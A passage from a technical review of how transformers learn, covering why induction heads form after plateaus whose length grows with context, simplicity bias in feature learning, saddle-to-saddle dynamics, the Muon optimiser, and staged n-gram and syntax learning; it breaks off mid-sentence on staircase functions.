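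The network has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer, and each layer's output is appended to the residual stream instead of being added to it. That makes 28D² weights, or 7,168 for D = 16. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. All weights start at exactly zero.
2. Each step uses the population loss, meaning the average over all possible examples, so the gradient has no noise.
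3. The data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all the item and label vectors together, or all the position vectors together, leaves their distribution unchanged.

Suppose G is the block of the average gradient that governs how items match items. Applying a rotation or reflection E to the data turns G into EGEᵀ. The transformed data have the same distribution, so the average gradient cannot change, and G = EGEᵀ for every such E. Flipping the sign of one coordinate flips the sign of that coordinate's off-diagonal entries, so they must be zero. The diagonal entries must all be equal, because swapping two coordinates swaps their diagonal entries. G is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix.

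Each block that compares positions has two coefficients, one for the identity and one for M, and blocks that mix tokens with positions are zero. This leaves 3 parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output. Zero weights fit this pattern and every gradient step preserves it, so training that starts from zero stays within these 19 dimensions, however large D and N are.

Musat and colleagues found by experiment that training uses only three of the 19 numbers, which the proof doesn't show. The three that correspond to p, m and c were much larger than the rest at the end of training. When the researchers trained only those three, the loss curve looked almost the same but fell slightly earlier.

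### Where the square comes from

To calculate how long the three numbers take, Musat and colleagues add more assumptions. Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, all the vectors are perpendicular with length one, and the query always refers to the last pair. The loss is then an explicit formula in p, m, c and N. For long contexts, its early gradients simplify to

dc/dt ≈ (1 − c)/N

dm/dt ≈ c·eᵖ/(2N²)

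dp/dt ≈ m · dm/dt

With uniform attention, the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of what the second layer retrieves, so c learns at a rate of order 1/N. The signal for m is diluted twice. The second layer gives the correct label only about 1/(2N) of its attention, and the label can be recognised only by the copy of its item, which makes up about 1/(2N) of what the first layer wrote at the label's position. Multiplying these two factors gives the N² in the second equation.

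Once c has settled near 1, the third equation gives p ≈ m²/2. This is the relation that g and w had in Zucchet and colleagues' toy model, and it leads to the same integral:

t ≈ 2N² ∫₀^∞ exp(−m²/2) dm ≈ 2.5N²

The table shows approximate times from these equations.

| Event | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| c reaches ½ | 22 | 44 |
| m reaches ½ | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| p reaches ½ | 1,800 | 7,100 |
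| Loss falls sharply | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Doubling the context therefore doubles the time for c and roughly quadruples the times for m and p. Musat and colleagues prove more generally that the numbers always reach ½ in the order c, m, p, and that for long contexts the total time grows in proportion to N². Their simulations showed the same quadratic growth.

They count the induction head as present once all three numbers exceed ½, but in a long context the head doesn't work until well after that. With 32 pairs, when p reaches ½, the correct label still gets only 1.6% of the attention, about the same as every other token. The partial solution is also hard to see in the loss, because learning c alone lowers it only from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.984 for 32 pairs.

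The result depends on the rule that the query refers to the last pair. If the pair could be anywhere, labels near the start would have fewer earlier tokens to average over, so their copies would be less diluted. Averaged over positions, the early signal for m would then be stronger by a factor of roughly ln N + 1, and the growth should be a little slower than quadratic.

The equations also predict that clamping the first layer to perfect previous-token copying removes one of the two dilutions, so the wait grows like N instead of N². For 32 pairs, the wait falls from about 2,500 units of time to under 100. Singh and colleagues saw a much smaller gain from this clamp, but their sequences had only two pairs, so there was little dilution to remove. Repeating their experiment with longer sequences would test the prediction directly.

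### A flat region with a slight tilt

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task in which tokens recur. Each sequence moves at random among ten states, with its own transition probabilities. A transformer first predicts the next state from how often each state has appeared in the sequence. Much later, it suddenly learns to use what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which requires an induction head.

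Gibson and colleagues cut the transformer down to eight numbers plus a set of position scores, which was possible because the ten states are interchangeable. Most of these stayed at zero in training, and two numbers, again p and m, accounted for the transition. From the start of training, the output gives some weight to what the second layer retrieves, so c in effect starts above zero.

A rough calculation suggests that the loss near p = m = 0 changes only through the product pm. The starting point would then be a saddle, and making both numbers negative would lower the loss just as well as making both positive. That is the ambiguity that sent four of Reddy's six runs to a poor solution. Yet transformers on this task reliably form the induction head. A more careful calculation finds two small slopes that both point the right way:

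dp/dt ≈ F/(3N)

dm/dt ≈ I·H_N/(3N)

Here F is about 0.08 for this task, I is a positive constant, and H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like ln N.

The slope in p exists because a random sequence of this kind is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little by itself. The slope in m exists because, if B often follows A, the tokens before a B include slightly more A's than usual. Even a uniform average over those tokens therefore contains a weak signal of A, which the second layer can begin to match on. Neither effect is part of the final solution, but together they give an almost flat loss surface a slight slope towards it. When p and m reach about 1, the softmax functions dominate and the loss drops sharply, as in Reddy's model.

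Gibson and colleagues tested the first slope by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random one. This removes the tendency to return but does not change the longer-range statistics. As predicted, m still grew in proportion to time, but p now grew in proportion to the square of time, because p could not grow until m had begun to.

The predicted wait is proportional to N/H_N, so lengthening the sequence from 256 to 512 states makes it about 1.8 times longer, rather than four times. The other factor of N is probably missing because states repeat. In Musat and colleagues' task, each item appears once before the query, and its share of the attention shrinks as the sequence grows. With ten possible states, the current one recurs about N/10 times, so the combined share of the useful positions stays the same. The logarithm comes from the early positions, as it would in Musat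 and colleagues' task if the queried pair were placed at random.

A two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward layer followed the N/H_N law when it had to predict only the last state. A more standard transformer, trained to predict every state, followed a similar law, 2N/(ln N)², but only with plain stochastic gradient descent and simple position scores. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduced effects the theory doesn't capture.

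### Proofs that train one layer at a time

An older approach makes the mathematics manageable by training the layers in stages and freezing the rest. These proofs keep whole weight matrices instead of three numbers, so they show how a gradient can find the right entries.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses sequences of characters in which each trigger character is always followed by the same character, chosen at random for each sequence. The paper proves that three gradient steps can build the induction head if the first updates the output matrix, the second updates the second attention layer, and the third updates the first attention layer. The output matrix can learn while attention is uniform because the correct next character is certain to appear somewhere in the sequence, while other characters may not.

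Their experiments support this order. When they froze parts of the network for the first 300 steps, the attention layers learned nothing unless the output matrix had learned first. The output matrix could learn the right associations on its own, but accuracy stayed poor. Learning was also easier when the second attention layer trained before the first than in the reverse order, though training both together worked best.

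Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study sequences in which each token depends on one earlier token, whose position the network has to learn. They prove that the gradient for a pair of positions measures the mutual information between them, which is how much one token reveals about the other. A token shares the most information with the one it directly depends on, because information can only be lost along a chain of dependencies. The first layer therefore learns to attend to that position. If every token depends on the one before it, the result is an induction head. The proof covers training all the way to the lowest possible loss.

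Proofs that train the weights in stages are weak evidence about the order in which ordinary training learns them, because the theorist chooses the order. *Birth of a Transformer* trains from the output backwards, whereas *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) trains the first layer's position weights, freezes them, and then trains the second layer. In Musat and colleagues' equations, training the first layer first would fail from a zero start, because p gets no signal while m is zero. It can work only if the second layer begins with some ability to match.

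### How far the models agree

| Model | Proved or derived | Observed in experiments | Wait after doubling the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Slopes at the start of a hand-built loss | Full networks also become unreliable when K = N | Not predicted |
| Musat and colleagues | Training stays in 19 dimensions; order and N² law if only three numbers learn | Three numbers are enough | 4 times |
| Gibson and colleagues | Approximate early growth of p and m | Two numbers account for the transition | About 1.8 times |

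In models that train all the parts together, matching starts to grow before previous-token attention. If the output also has to be learned, it comes before both. The evidence that the output comes first is strong, since Bietti and colleagues' freezing experiments and Han and Ghoshdastidar's proof both support it. The evidence that matching precedes previous-token attention is weaker, because it comes mostly from the small models, and in Reddy's full network the two attention patterns appeared at practically the same moment.

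Ordinary training breaks most of the assumptions; for example, weights start at random values, not at zero. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the earlier proof to attention-only transformers with many layers and heads, and to a wider class of tasks. They proved that a network that starts inside the small set of dimensions stays there. They observed, but did not prove, that a network starting outside is drawn towards it. They also found that when several circuits could solve a task, the starting weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. A fixed order of learning may therefore be too simple a description for a network with many heads.

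The quadratic law is especially fragile because it comes from gradients that shrink like 1/N², and Adam rescales small gradients. It also assumes that all tokens are interchangeable and that the answer appears only once. Even so, the law comes close to the growth that Zucchet and colleagues measured on associative recall.

In language models, the law fails outright when time is measured in training steps, because the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives fewer steps for longer contexts. Extra tokens in each step can help only when the gradient is noisy. Measured in tokens, the wait does grow with context length, but by far less than fourfold.

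Repetition in the text explains the rest for the ten-state task, but apparently not in experiments by Aoyama and colleagues. When they varied the share of text passages with repeated pairs, keeping context and batch size fixed, more repetition made the heads form faster once they had started but had no clear effect on when they started. They attribute the earlier start to the number of tokens in each step, which none of the small models includes.

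## Simplicity bias as an order of learning and as a final preference

The term "simplicity bias" covers two separate claims. The first is that a network learns simple rules before complex ones, though it may still learn the complex ones later. The second is that even the finished network never uses the complex rule, however well that rule predicts.

Whether a network learns more than a simple rule depends largely on how much loss that rule leaves. On a plateau, the partial solution still has a high loss, so a better rule would reduce it, even if the gradient towards that rule is weak. When a simple rule fits every training example, the loss approaches zero and there is almost no gradient left to change what the network has learned.

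### A choice between two perfect features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests the second claim on data where several features predict the label. It measures a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels, needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. Fewer pieces means a simpler feature. A linear feature has all the positive examples on one side, so it needs one piece. In a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate in k bands, so it needs k − 1 pieces.

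One of their datasets has a linear feature x₁ and a 3-slab feature x₂:

| Label | x₁ | x₂ | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/4 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1/4 |

Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. The rule for x₁ needs one threshold, at 0, and the rule for x₂ needs two, at −½ and ½.

At the start of training, x₁ gives a much stronger signal than x₂. The product of x₁ and the label is always 1, while the product of x₂ and the label averages 0 because the +1s and −1s cancel, so a linear model gets no signal from x₂. A hidden unit with a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, gets a signal from x₂ only if it already responds more often to one of the positive bands than to the other. With 98 coordinates of pure noise in the data and starting weights of about 0.01, the signal to the x₂ weight is about 4% of the signal to the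 x₁ weight.

Learning x₁ then weakens the signal from x₂ further. Units that push the output towards the positive label start responding to both positive bands, whose contributions again cancel, while units that push it towards the negative label start responding only where x₂ is 0. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer soon reaches a very low error on this kind of data while its x₂ weights barely change.

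### Shuffling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network uses by shuffling one feature's values between examples, which removed its connection to the label. They then measured how well the network's outputs still separated the two classes, using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation.

In a larger dataset, one linear feature and 49 5-slab features each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling only the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 others left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent, so they could learn the slabs. They also preferred a 5-slab feature to 7-slab ones. Both kinds are symmetric around zero and so have no linear signal, which means the lack of one can't fully explain the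 preference for simpler features.

The result was the same with images that had a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digits. Shuffling the digits reduced the AUC to 0.50–0.52, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet one network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

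Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts better. Shah and colleagues combined a linear feature that was right 95% of the time with 7-slab features that were always right. The networks relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data, even with the best of 180 training settings. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples that the linear rule got wrong. Memorising removed most of the loss that could have led them to learn the slab features. Networks can't reduce their loss this way in experiments such as Gopalani and Hu's, where every batch is new.

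Common remedies such as Adam and dropout did not change the preference for simple features. Ensembles of up to ten networks did no better than a single network when one simple but noisy feature was present, because every member relied on it and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to fool the network, made networks more robust because they combined several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones. With larger alterations, training failed altogether.

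Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same bias explains many failures on real data. They did not test transformers.

### A preference or a very long plateau

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, gave small GPT-style transformers a similar choice. Each feature was a parity over about half the bits in its part of the input. Five weak features, each with a few bits, matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, the transformer fitted almost all of them but generally failed to use the strong feature when that feature had 10 or more bits. When Paren drew new examples at every step, which rules out memorising, the transformer often did even worse over 100,000 steps, whereas a feed-forward network improved.

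This could be a final preference, or it could be a plateau that outlasted the training run. Another of Paren's experiments shows that the two are easy to confuse. A transformer had to learn a single 18-bit parity, with no simpler feature available. After 10,000 steps on a training set of 80,000 examples, its accuracy was still about 50%, even on the training data. With 100,000 steps, it solved the task perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues' stalled transformers also succeeded with longer training.

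With only 10,000 steps, training on 8,000 examples gave 76% test accuracy, compared with 50% for 80,000 examples. More varied data slowed learning, which fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that repetition shortens plateaus.

Paren also found that transformers did better than feed-forward networks with noisy labels but worse with parities over many bits. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

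### Averages first, then pairs

The evidence for an order of learning comes from more realistic data. In a set of images, first-order statistics include the average value of each pixel. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, measured when image classifiers, including vision transformers, use each kind of statistic. In one test, they edited images of one class so that their averages and pair statistics matched those of another class. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network labeled more than 40% of the edited images as the other class, compared with 10% expected by chance.

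A second test used random images that shared only the low-order statistics of a class. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images with only first-order information than on images that also had second-order information. On most datasets, accuracy on both kinds of image then declined. The networks used simple statistics first and later relied on them less, so here learning them first did not lead to a final preference for them. Language models likewise learn the frequencies of single tokens before those of token pairs.

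Belrose and colleagues explain the order informally by expanding the average loss around the mean input μ. For a single input number x, this gives

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)·E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ)·E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

The divisors 2, 6, 24 and so on grow quickly, so higher-order statistics should contribute little to the loss at first. This makes this order of learning plausible but does not prove it.

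Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found loss plateaus that match this order. They generated sequences in which tokens depended on each other in groups of four, and trained a simplified three-layer transformer whose attention weights do not depend on the content of the sequence. The loss stalled first at the level of the best model that uses only pairs, then at that of the best model that uses groups of three, before the transformer learned the full pattern.

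Rende and colleagues made artificial versions of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, that kept only interactions among up to 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They trained a BERT-style model, which fills in missing words, on the original stories and tested it on each version. Its loss stopped improving after roughly 10,000 steps on the 3-token version and 30,000 on the 9-token version, but was still falling at 100,000 on the 33-token version. A small GPT-style model learned in the same order, but its loss fell in a single decline, so an order of learning doesn't always produce visible plateaus. The artificial texts are approximate because the sampling method may leave some unwanted correlations.

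### From one saddle to the next

A path through several saddle points can explain both the order of learning and the loss plateaus. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) applies this account to fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. In this theory, a solution is simple if it needs few hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Near each saddle, the network behaves like a smaller one, with the unused units close to zero. Then one more unit grows large enough to matter, the loss drops, and training approaches the next saddle.

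A small example has two components, with strengths 4 and 1:

L = ½(4 − a₁b₁)² + ½(1 − a₂b₂)²

All four numbers start at 0.001, where the loss is 8.5. Under gradient descent in very small steps, each number at first grows exponentially at a rate equal to its component's strength. The stronger component is half learned after 1.9 units of time and the weaker one after 6.9. In between, training passes near a saddle where a₁b₁ is 4, a₂b₂ is 0 and the loss is 0.5. From time 2.5 to time 5, the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.48.

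Rende and colleagues' simplified transformer has a similar structure. If the first layer's weights are exactly zero, they get no gradient. If they are slightly above zero, they can grow at a rate proportional to their size, but only when the data contain interactions among three or more tokens. The last layer therefore learns interactions between pairs of tokens first.

These theories usually assume very small starting weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves results about the escape from the first saddle but only suggests that a series of others follows.

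### Muon and the loss of the order

The order also depends on the optimiser. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, rescales the gradient of each weight matrix so that all its independent directions have about the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version, which would make all four numbers in the example above grow at the same constant speed. At a speed of 1, the weaker component would be complete at time 1 and the stronger one at time 2, with no saddle on the way. This is the reverse of the order under gradient descent, although the times for the two optimisers are not comparable.

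Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for linear attention. Gradient descent learns one head at a time, while a simplified version of Muon learns all the heads at the same time. The proof requires starting weights that already line up with the structure of the data.

They also tested the full Muon optimiser on a two-layer transformer with softmax. The model had to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, and it trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With stochastic gradient descent, it also learned to count in steps of −2, which were not in the training data, almost as well as in steps of 2. With Muon, it did poorly on steps of −2 and spread its solution more evenly over its heads. In this case, learning one component at a time helped the model find a rule that the different step sizes share.

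In another experiment, images of handwritten digits also contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct label. A convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the shape of the digit for longer than one trained with Muon. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, the network trained with Muon relied on the shape for longer, because gradient descent now favoured the pixel.

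These are small experiments, and they do not show how Muon affects language models.

### Measures that disagree

Simplicity has no agreed definition. Besides linear pieces and statistical order, one common measure is sensitivity, which Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define for a rule f on n bits as

I[f] = Σᵢ P(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

This is the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped. The measures can rank the same two rules in opposite orders:

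| Measure | Majority of 101 bits | XOR of 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest statistics that separate the labels | Averages | Pairs |
| Sensitivity | 8.0 | 2 |

Majority is simpler by the first two measures and XOR by the third. Flipping one of the 101 bits changes the majority only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time, so on average there are about eight bits whose individual flips would change the majority.

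Frequency (how rapidly a rule's output varies across the input) and the number of linear pieces can rank the simplicity of rules differently. A rule that is positive only within 0.01 of zero needs two pieces, but describing such a narrow band takes high frequencies. A rule with five wide bands needs four pieces but varies more slowly. Biderman and colleagues point out that the biases towards low frequencies and towards low-order statistics are not simply versions of each other.

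None of these measures reliably predicts how long a plateau lasts. The XOR of two bits has a sensitivity of 2 whether the input has 10 bits or 1,000, but the number of possible pairs rises from 45 to 499,500. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proposes a measure called the leap, which is tied to learning time. It is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once. If inputs are ±1, the product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, while the longer formula x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input. The longer formula is conjectured to be easier to learn, with a learning time that grows like d² for d inputs, compared with d³ for the product.

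The choice of measure also affects what counts as a failure. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits. The models learned parities and majorities well but usually failed to learn random rules that depend on a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. For such rules, the best predictor from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule. In those cases, a model that learns the best predictor has learned a simpler rule that fits the training data at least as well as the true one.

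Some researchers instead define simple features as the ones networks learn most easily. That avoids the disagreement but makes simplicity bias true by definition.

### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may be biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns in natural data tend to be simple. Minniti and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their network generally learned common parity tasks before rare ones.

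Shah and colleagues' data are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Every feature is present in every example, but a complex feature often splits a class into smaller, rarer groups. In the small slab dataset, for instance, x₁ = +1 covers all the positive examples, while each positive value of x₂ covers only half of them. A better test would make the complex rule common and the simple rule rare.

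The saddle-to-saddle theory partly supports the objection. In a linear network, each component is equally simple, and gradient descent learns the strongest first. A component's strength depends on both how often a pattern occurs and how large the pattern is in the input. Frequency alone can't explain the bright-pixel experiment. The pixel appeared in every image and its position always gave the answer, but changing only its brightness changed which feature the network favoured.

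## When a simple solution delays a better one

Knowing which partial solution a transformer has learned does not show how it affects the rest of training. It could be a step towards the full solution, if the network later builds on it. It could be a by-product, the best the network can do while some slower part is forming. Or it could be an obstacle that moves the weights in a direction that training later has to reverse. The loss curve can look the same in all three cases, but removing the partial solution should distinguish them. Without it, the full solution should take longer to learn if the partial one was a step, less time if it was an obstacle, and about the same time if it was a by-product.

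### Counting tokens and counting pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues tried this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), using sequences from random Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Each sequence has its own transition probabilities, as in Gibson and colleagues' ten-state task. Most of the experiments use two or three possible tokens and sequences 100 tokens long.

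Take a short sequence with two possible tokens:

0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0

The unigram rule predicts the next token from how often each token has appeared. Four of the ten are 1s, so it gives 1 a probability of 0.40. The bigram rule counts only what followed earlier copies of the current token, which is 0. Five earlier 0s have a successor, and in four cases it was a 1. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

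(c + 1)/(N + k) = (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.71

where c is the number of times a 1 followed, N is the number of earlier 0s and k is the number of possible tokens. The unigram rule therefore favours 0 here, while the bigram rule favours 1.

To see which rule a model was using, Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions with those of each rule by their KL divergence:

KL(q‖r) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ)

This is zero when the predictions q and r are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.42 to 1 has a divergence of 0.001 from the unigram rule and 0.19 from the bigram rule.

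A two-layer transformer began with nearly uniform predictions. Its predictions then became almost identical to those of the unigram rule, and its loss levelled off at that rule's loss. After a long period of slight improvement, the loss dropped again as the predictions moved away from the unigram rule and towards the bigram rule. By the end, the model had an induction head that averaged over all the earlier matches. One-layer transformers never did noticeably better than the unigram rule, even with eight times as much training. When the next token depended on the previous two, a larger model moved from the unigram rule to the bigram rule and then to the full trigram rule.

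The unigram phase could easily be a by-product, because a model that has learned to copy whatever it attends to will output the token frequencies while its attention is still uniform.

### Training without a useful unigram rule

To test this, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data. Let a be the probability of a 0 after a 0, and b the probability of a 0 after a 1. If a = b, the next token doesn't depend on the current one, so the unigram rule is the best possible. If b = 1 − a, both tokens are equally common in the long run, so the unigram rule is no better than guessing. The researchers trained transformers on a range of data approximately between these two extremes, then tested all of them on the original data, where a and b are independent.

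The transformers trained on data with uninformative unigrams learned much faster and had no long plateau. They also did well on the original data, so they had not merely learned an easier task. This suggests that the unigram rule was an obstacle to learning.

But the change in the data also altered the strength of the bigram signal. The correlation between neighbouring tokens in these chains is a − b, and its mean square is 1/6 in the original data, about 1/3 in the data with uninformative unigrams, and about 0.01 at the other extreme. The models that learned fastest were therefore also trained on the data with the strongest bigram signal. A cleaner test would use chains with b = 1 − a but give a − b the same distribution as in the original data. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from removing the unigram rule. Edelman and colleagues conclude only that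 the simpler solution may delay the better one.

### How the first layer goes wrong

Their theory offers a reason for the delay that does not depend on this experiment. It uses a minimal model with no softmax, which scores each possible next token i as follows:

score(i) = Σ_{t: x_t = i} Σ_r v_r · W(x_T, x_{t−r})

The outer sum covers every position t that holds token i. The number v_r is how much the first layer draws on the token r places back, and W measures how strongly the second layer matches the current token x_T to what the first layer retrieved. The bigram rule has v₁ = 1, every other v_r at zero, and W equal to 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. The unigram rule instead has v₀ = 1, so the first layer retrieves the token at position t itself, and W is 1 for every pair. The model then counts how often token i appears, regardless of the current token.

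Suppose all the weights start equal. Edelman and colleagues prove that the first gradient step on two-token chains already moves W in the right direction, raising its entries for identical tokens about four times as much as the others. The first layer gets no such help. Its update is proportional to

(T − r)(T − r + 1)/2

for a sequence of length T. With 100 tokens, this is 5,050 for the current token, 4,950 for the previous one and 1,275 for the token 50 places back. The update favours recent tokens, and the current one slightly more than the previous one, although only the previous one matters. If W has barely moved by then, the model is close to the unigram rule. After the second step, W favours identical tokens enough for the previous token to get the largest weight, at least in long sequences.

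The theory also predicts that, as a side effect, the first layer temporarily attends more to the tokens one, three and five positions back than to those two and four back. The full transformers developed the same pattern shortly before their loss dropped, which is good evidence that the minimal model captures part of how they learn.

Edelman and colleagues found that the minimal model spent little or no time at the unigram rule during training, even though it can express that rule exactly. A simpler solution is therefore not enough on its own to cause a plateau. They suggest that the delay depends on how fast the two layers learn relative to each other. If W changes slowly, the first layer has more time to move towards the current token.

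When b = 1 − a, the largest terms in the updates to the first layer and to W both disappear, and the first layer loses most of its pull towards the current token. According to this calculation, then, the unigram signal from uneven token frequencies gives the second layer a head start but misdirects the first. The experiment measures only the net effect of the two.

### Lower-order rules as near-stationary points

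An n-gram rule predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves that every lower-order rule is close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This explains why training slows down near these rules.

The slope of the loss for any weight θ is the average, over all sequences, of

Σᵢ (pᵢ − p*ᵢ) · ∂ln pᵢ/∂θ

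where p is the model's prediction and p* gives the true probabilities. Suppose the next token is 0 with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another, and the two contexts differ only in a token two places back. A model using the bigram rule predicts 0.5 in both. It is wrong by 0.4 each time, but in opposite directions. If changing a weight has the same effect in both contexts, the errors cancel and that weight gets no gradient.

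Only a weight that responds to the older token could benefit. In Varre and colleagues' construction, the head that would fetch this token and the second-layer weights that would read it are both switched off. Changing either alone has no effect, so neither gets a gradient. The product model of induction heads has the same difficulty.

The proof holds in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. With finite sequences some slope remains, as Gibson and colleagues found for the step from unigrams to bigrams. In Varre and colleagues' trigram experiment, with five possible tokens and sequences of 32 tokens, both first-layer heads initially learned to attend to the previous token. The loss stalled until one of them switched to the token two positions back.

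This explains why training pauses at the bigram rule, but it does not show that the rule makes training longer overall. Uniform attention is also a near-stationary point, so a network that avoided the bigram rule might stall for just as long elsewhere.

Trained models do not seem to keep the lower-order rules for later use. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained only on chains where each token depends on the previous three make poor predictions on simpler chains. They still use the statistics of three-token contexts when the bigram rule would be enough, although they may have reused parts of the mechanism behind that rule.

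### A partial solution that remains in use

In Yüksel and colleagues' task with three groups of earlier positions, by contrast, the model adds up the groups' contributions, so the simple rule is part of the full one. To measure how much the model had learned, they trained reference models with context limited to 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each reference model in turn, so it extended its first solution instead of replacing it.

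Even here, the partial solution delays further learning, because once all the heads attend to the most important group, softmax leaves them almost no gradient to move elsewhere. When one head does start to move, its new values are wrong for the tokens it still partly attends to. The other heads temporarily learn opposite values to cancel this error. Yüksel and colleagues derived this compensation from a simplified model and then found it in a small transformer.

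The stages also depend on how unequal the groups are in importance and on the amount of training data. When all three groups mattered equally, the model learned one first, apparently by chance, and then the other two together. With only 600 training sequences, the model gave the least important group very little attention, even after it had begun to overfit. Early stopping on small datasets favoured rules that used only the most important groups.

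### Grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) looked for competition between strategies in BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in masked words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. In their runs, it appeared suddenly, as part of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards.

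They then controlled this structure by adding a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ · (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs of each kind.

| Attention to grammatically linked words | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 |
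| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 |

Penalising the structure throughout training kept the model from reaching normal grammar scores, so the structure is a step towards grammatical ability. Under the penalty, the loss also began to fall steeply at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. The model had apparently found another strategy, which relies more on distant words and less on word order and grammar, and the structure seems to compete with it.

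The results depended heavily on how long the penalty lasted. After 3,000 steps with the penalty, the syntactic structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty well past step 6,000, the sudden rise in syntactic attention weakened and eventually disappeared. Lifting the penalty just as the model was learning the alternative strategy gave worse results on every measure of quality than lifting it earlier or later.

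However, the brief penalty lowered the loss by only 0.02 at 100,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues had chosen the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at that point. By 300,000 steps there was no significant difference. So the syntactic structure at most delayed other useful learning.

It is also unclear whether this is simplicity bias. Chen and colleagues regard the syntactic structure as the simpler strategy, partly because people can interpret it and partly because one measure of the model's complexity fell just before it appeared. But under the penalty the model learned the alternative strategy much earlier, so that strategy may be at least as easy to learn. The experiments are better evidence that the two strategies compete than that the model prefers the simpler one.

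### Staircases and leaps

Simple components can also speed up learning greatly. The clearest mathematical example uses functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1. If the target is x₁x₂, a form of XOR, neither input alone predicts it, so the network gets very little signal about which inputs to use.

If the target is instead x₁ + x₁x₂, the network can learn x₁ directly, and some of its hidden units become active mainly when x₁ = 1. On those examples x₁x₂ equals x₂, so x₂ now has a direct signal too.

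In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that networks can learn functions with this kind of structure efficiently, at least when they train one layer at a time. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for learning in a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs, d. The condition is that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input.

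The leap L from *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* extends this to larger jumps. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds, with the terms in the most favourable order. For example,
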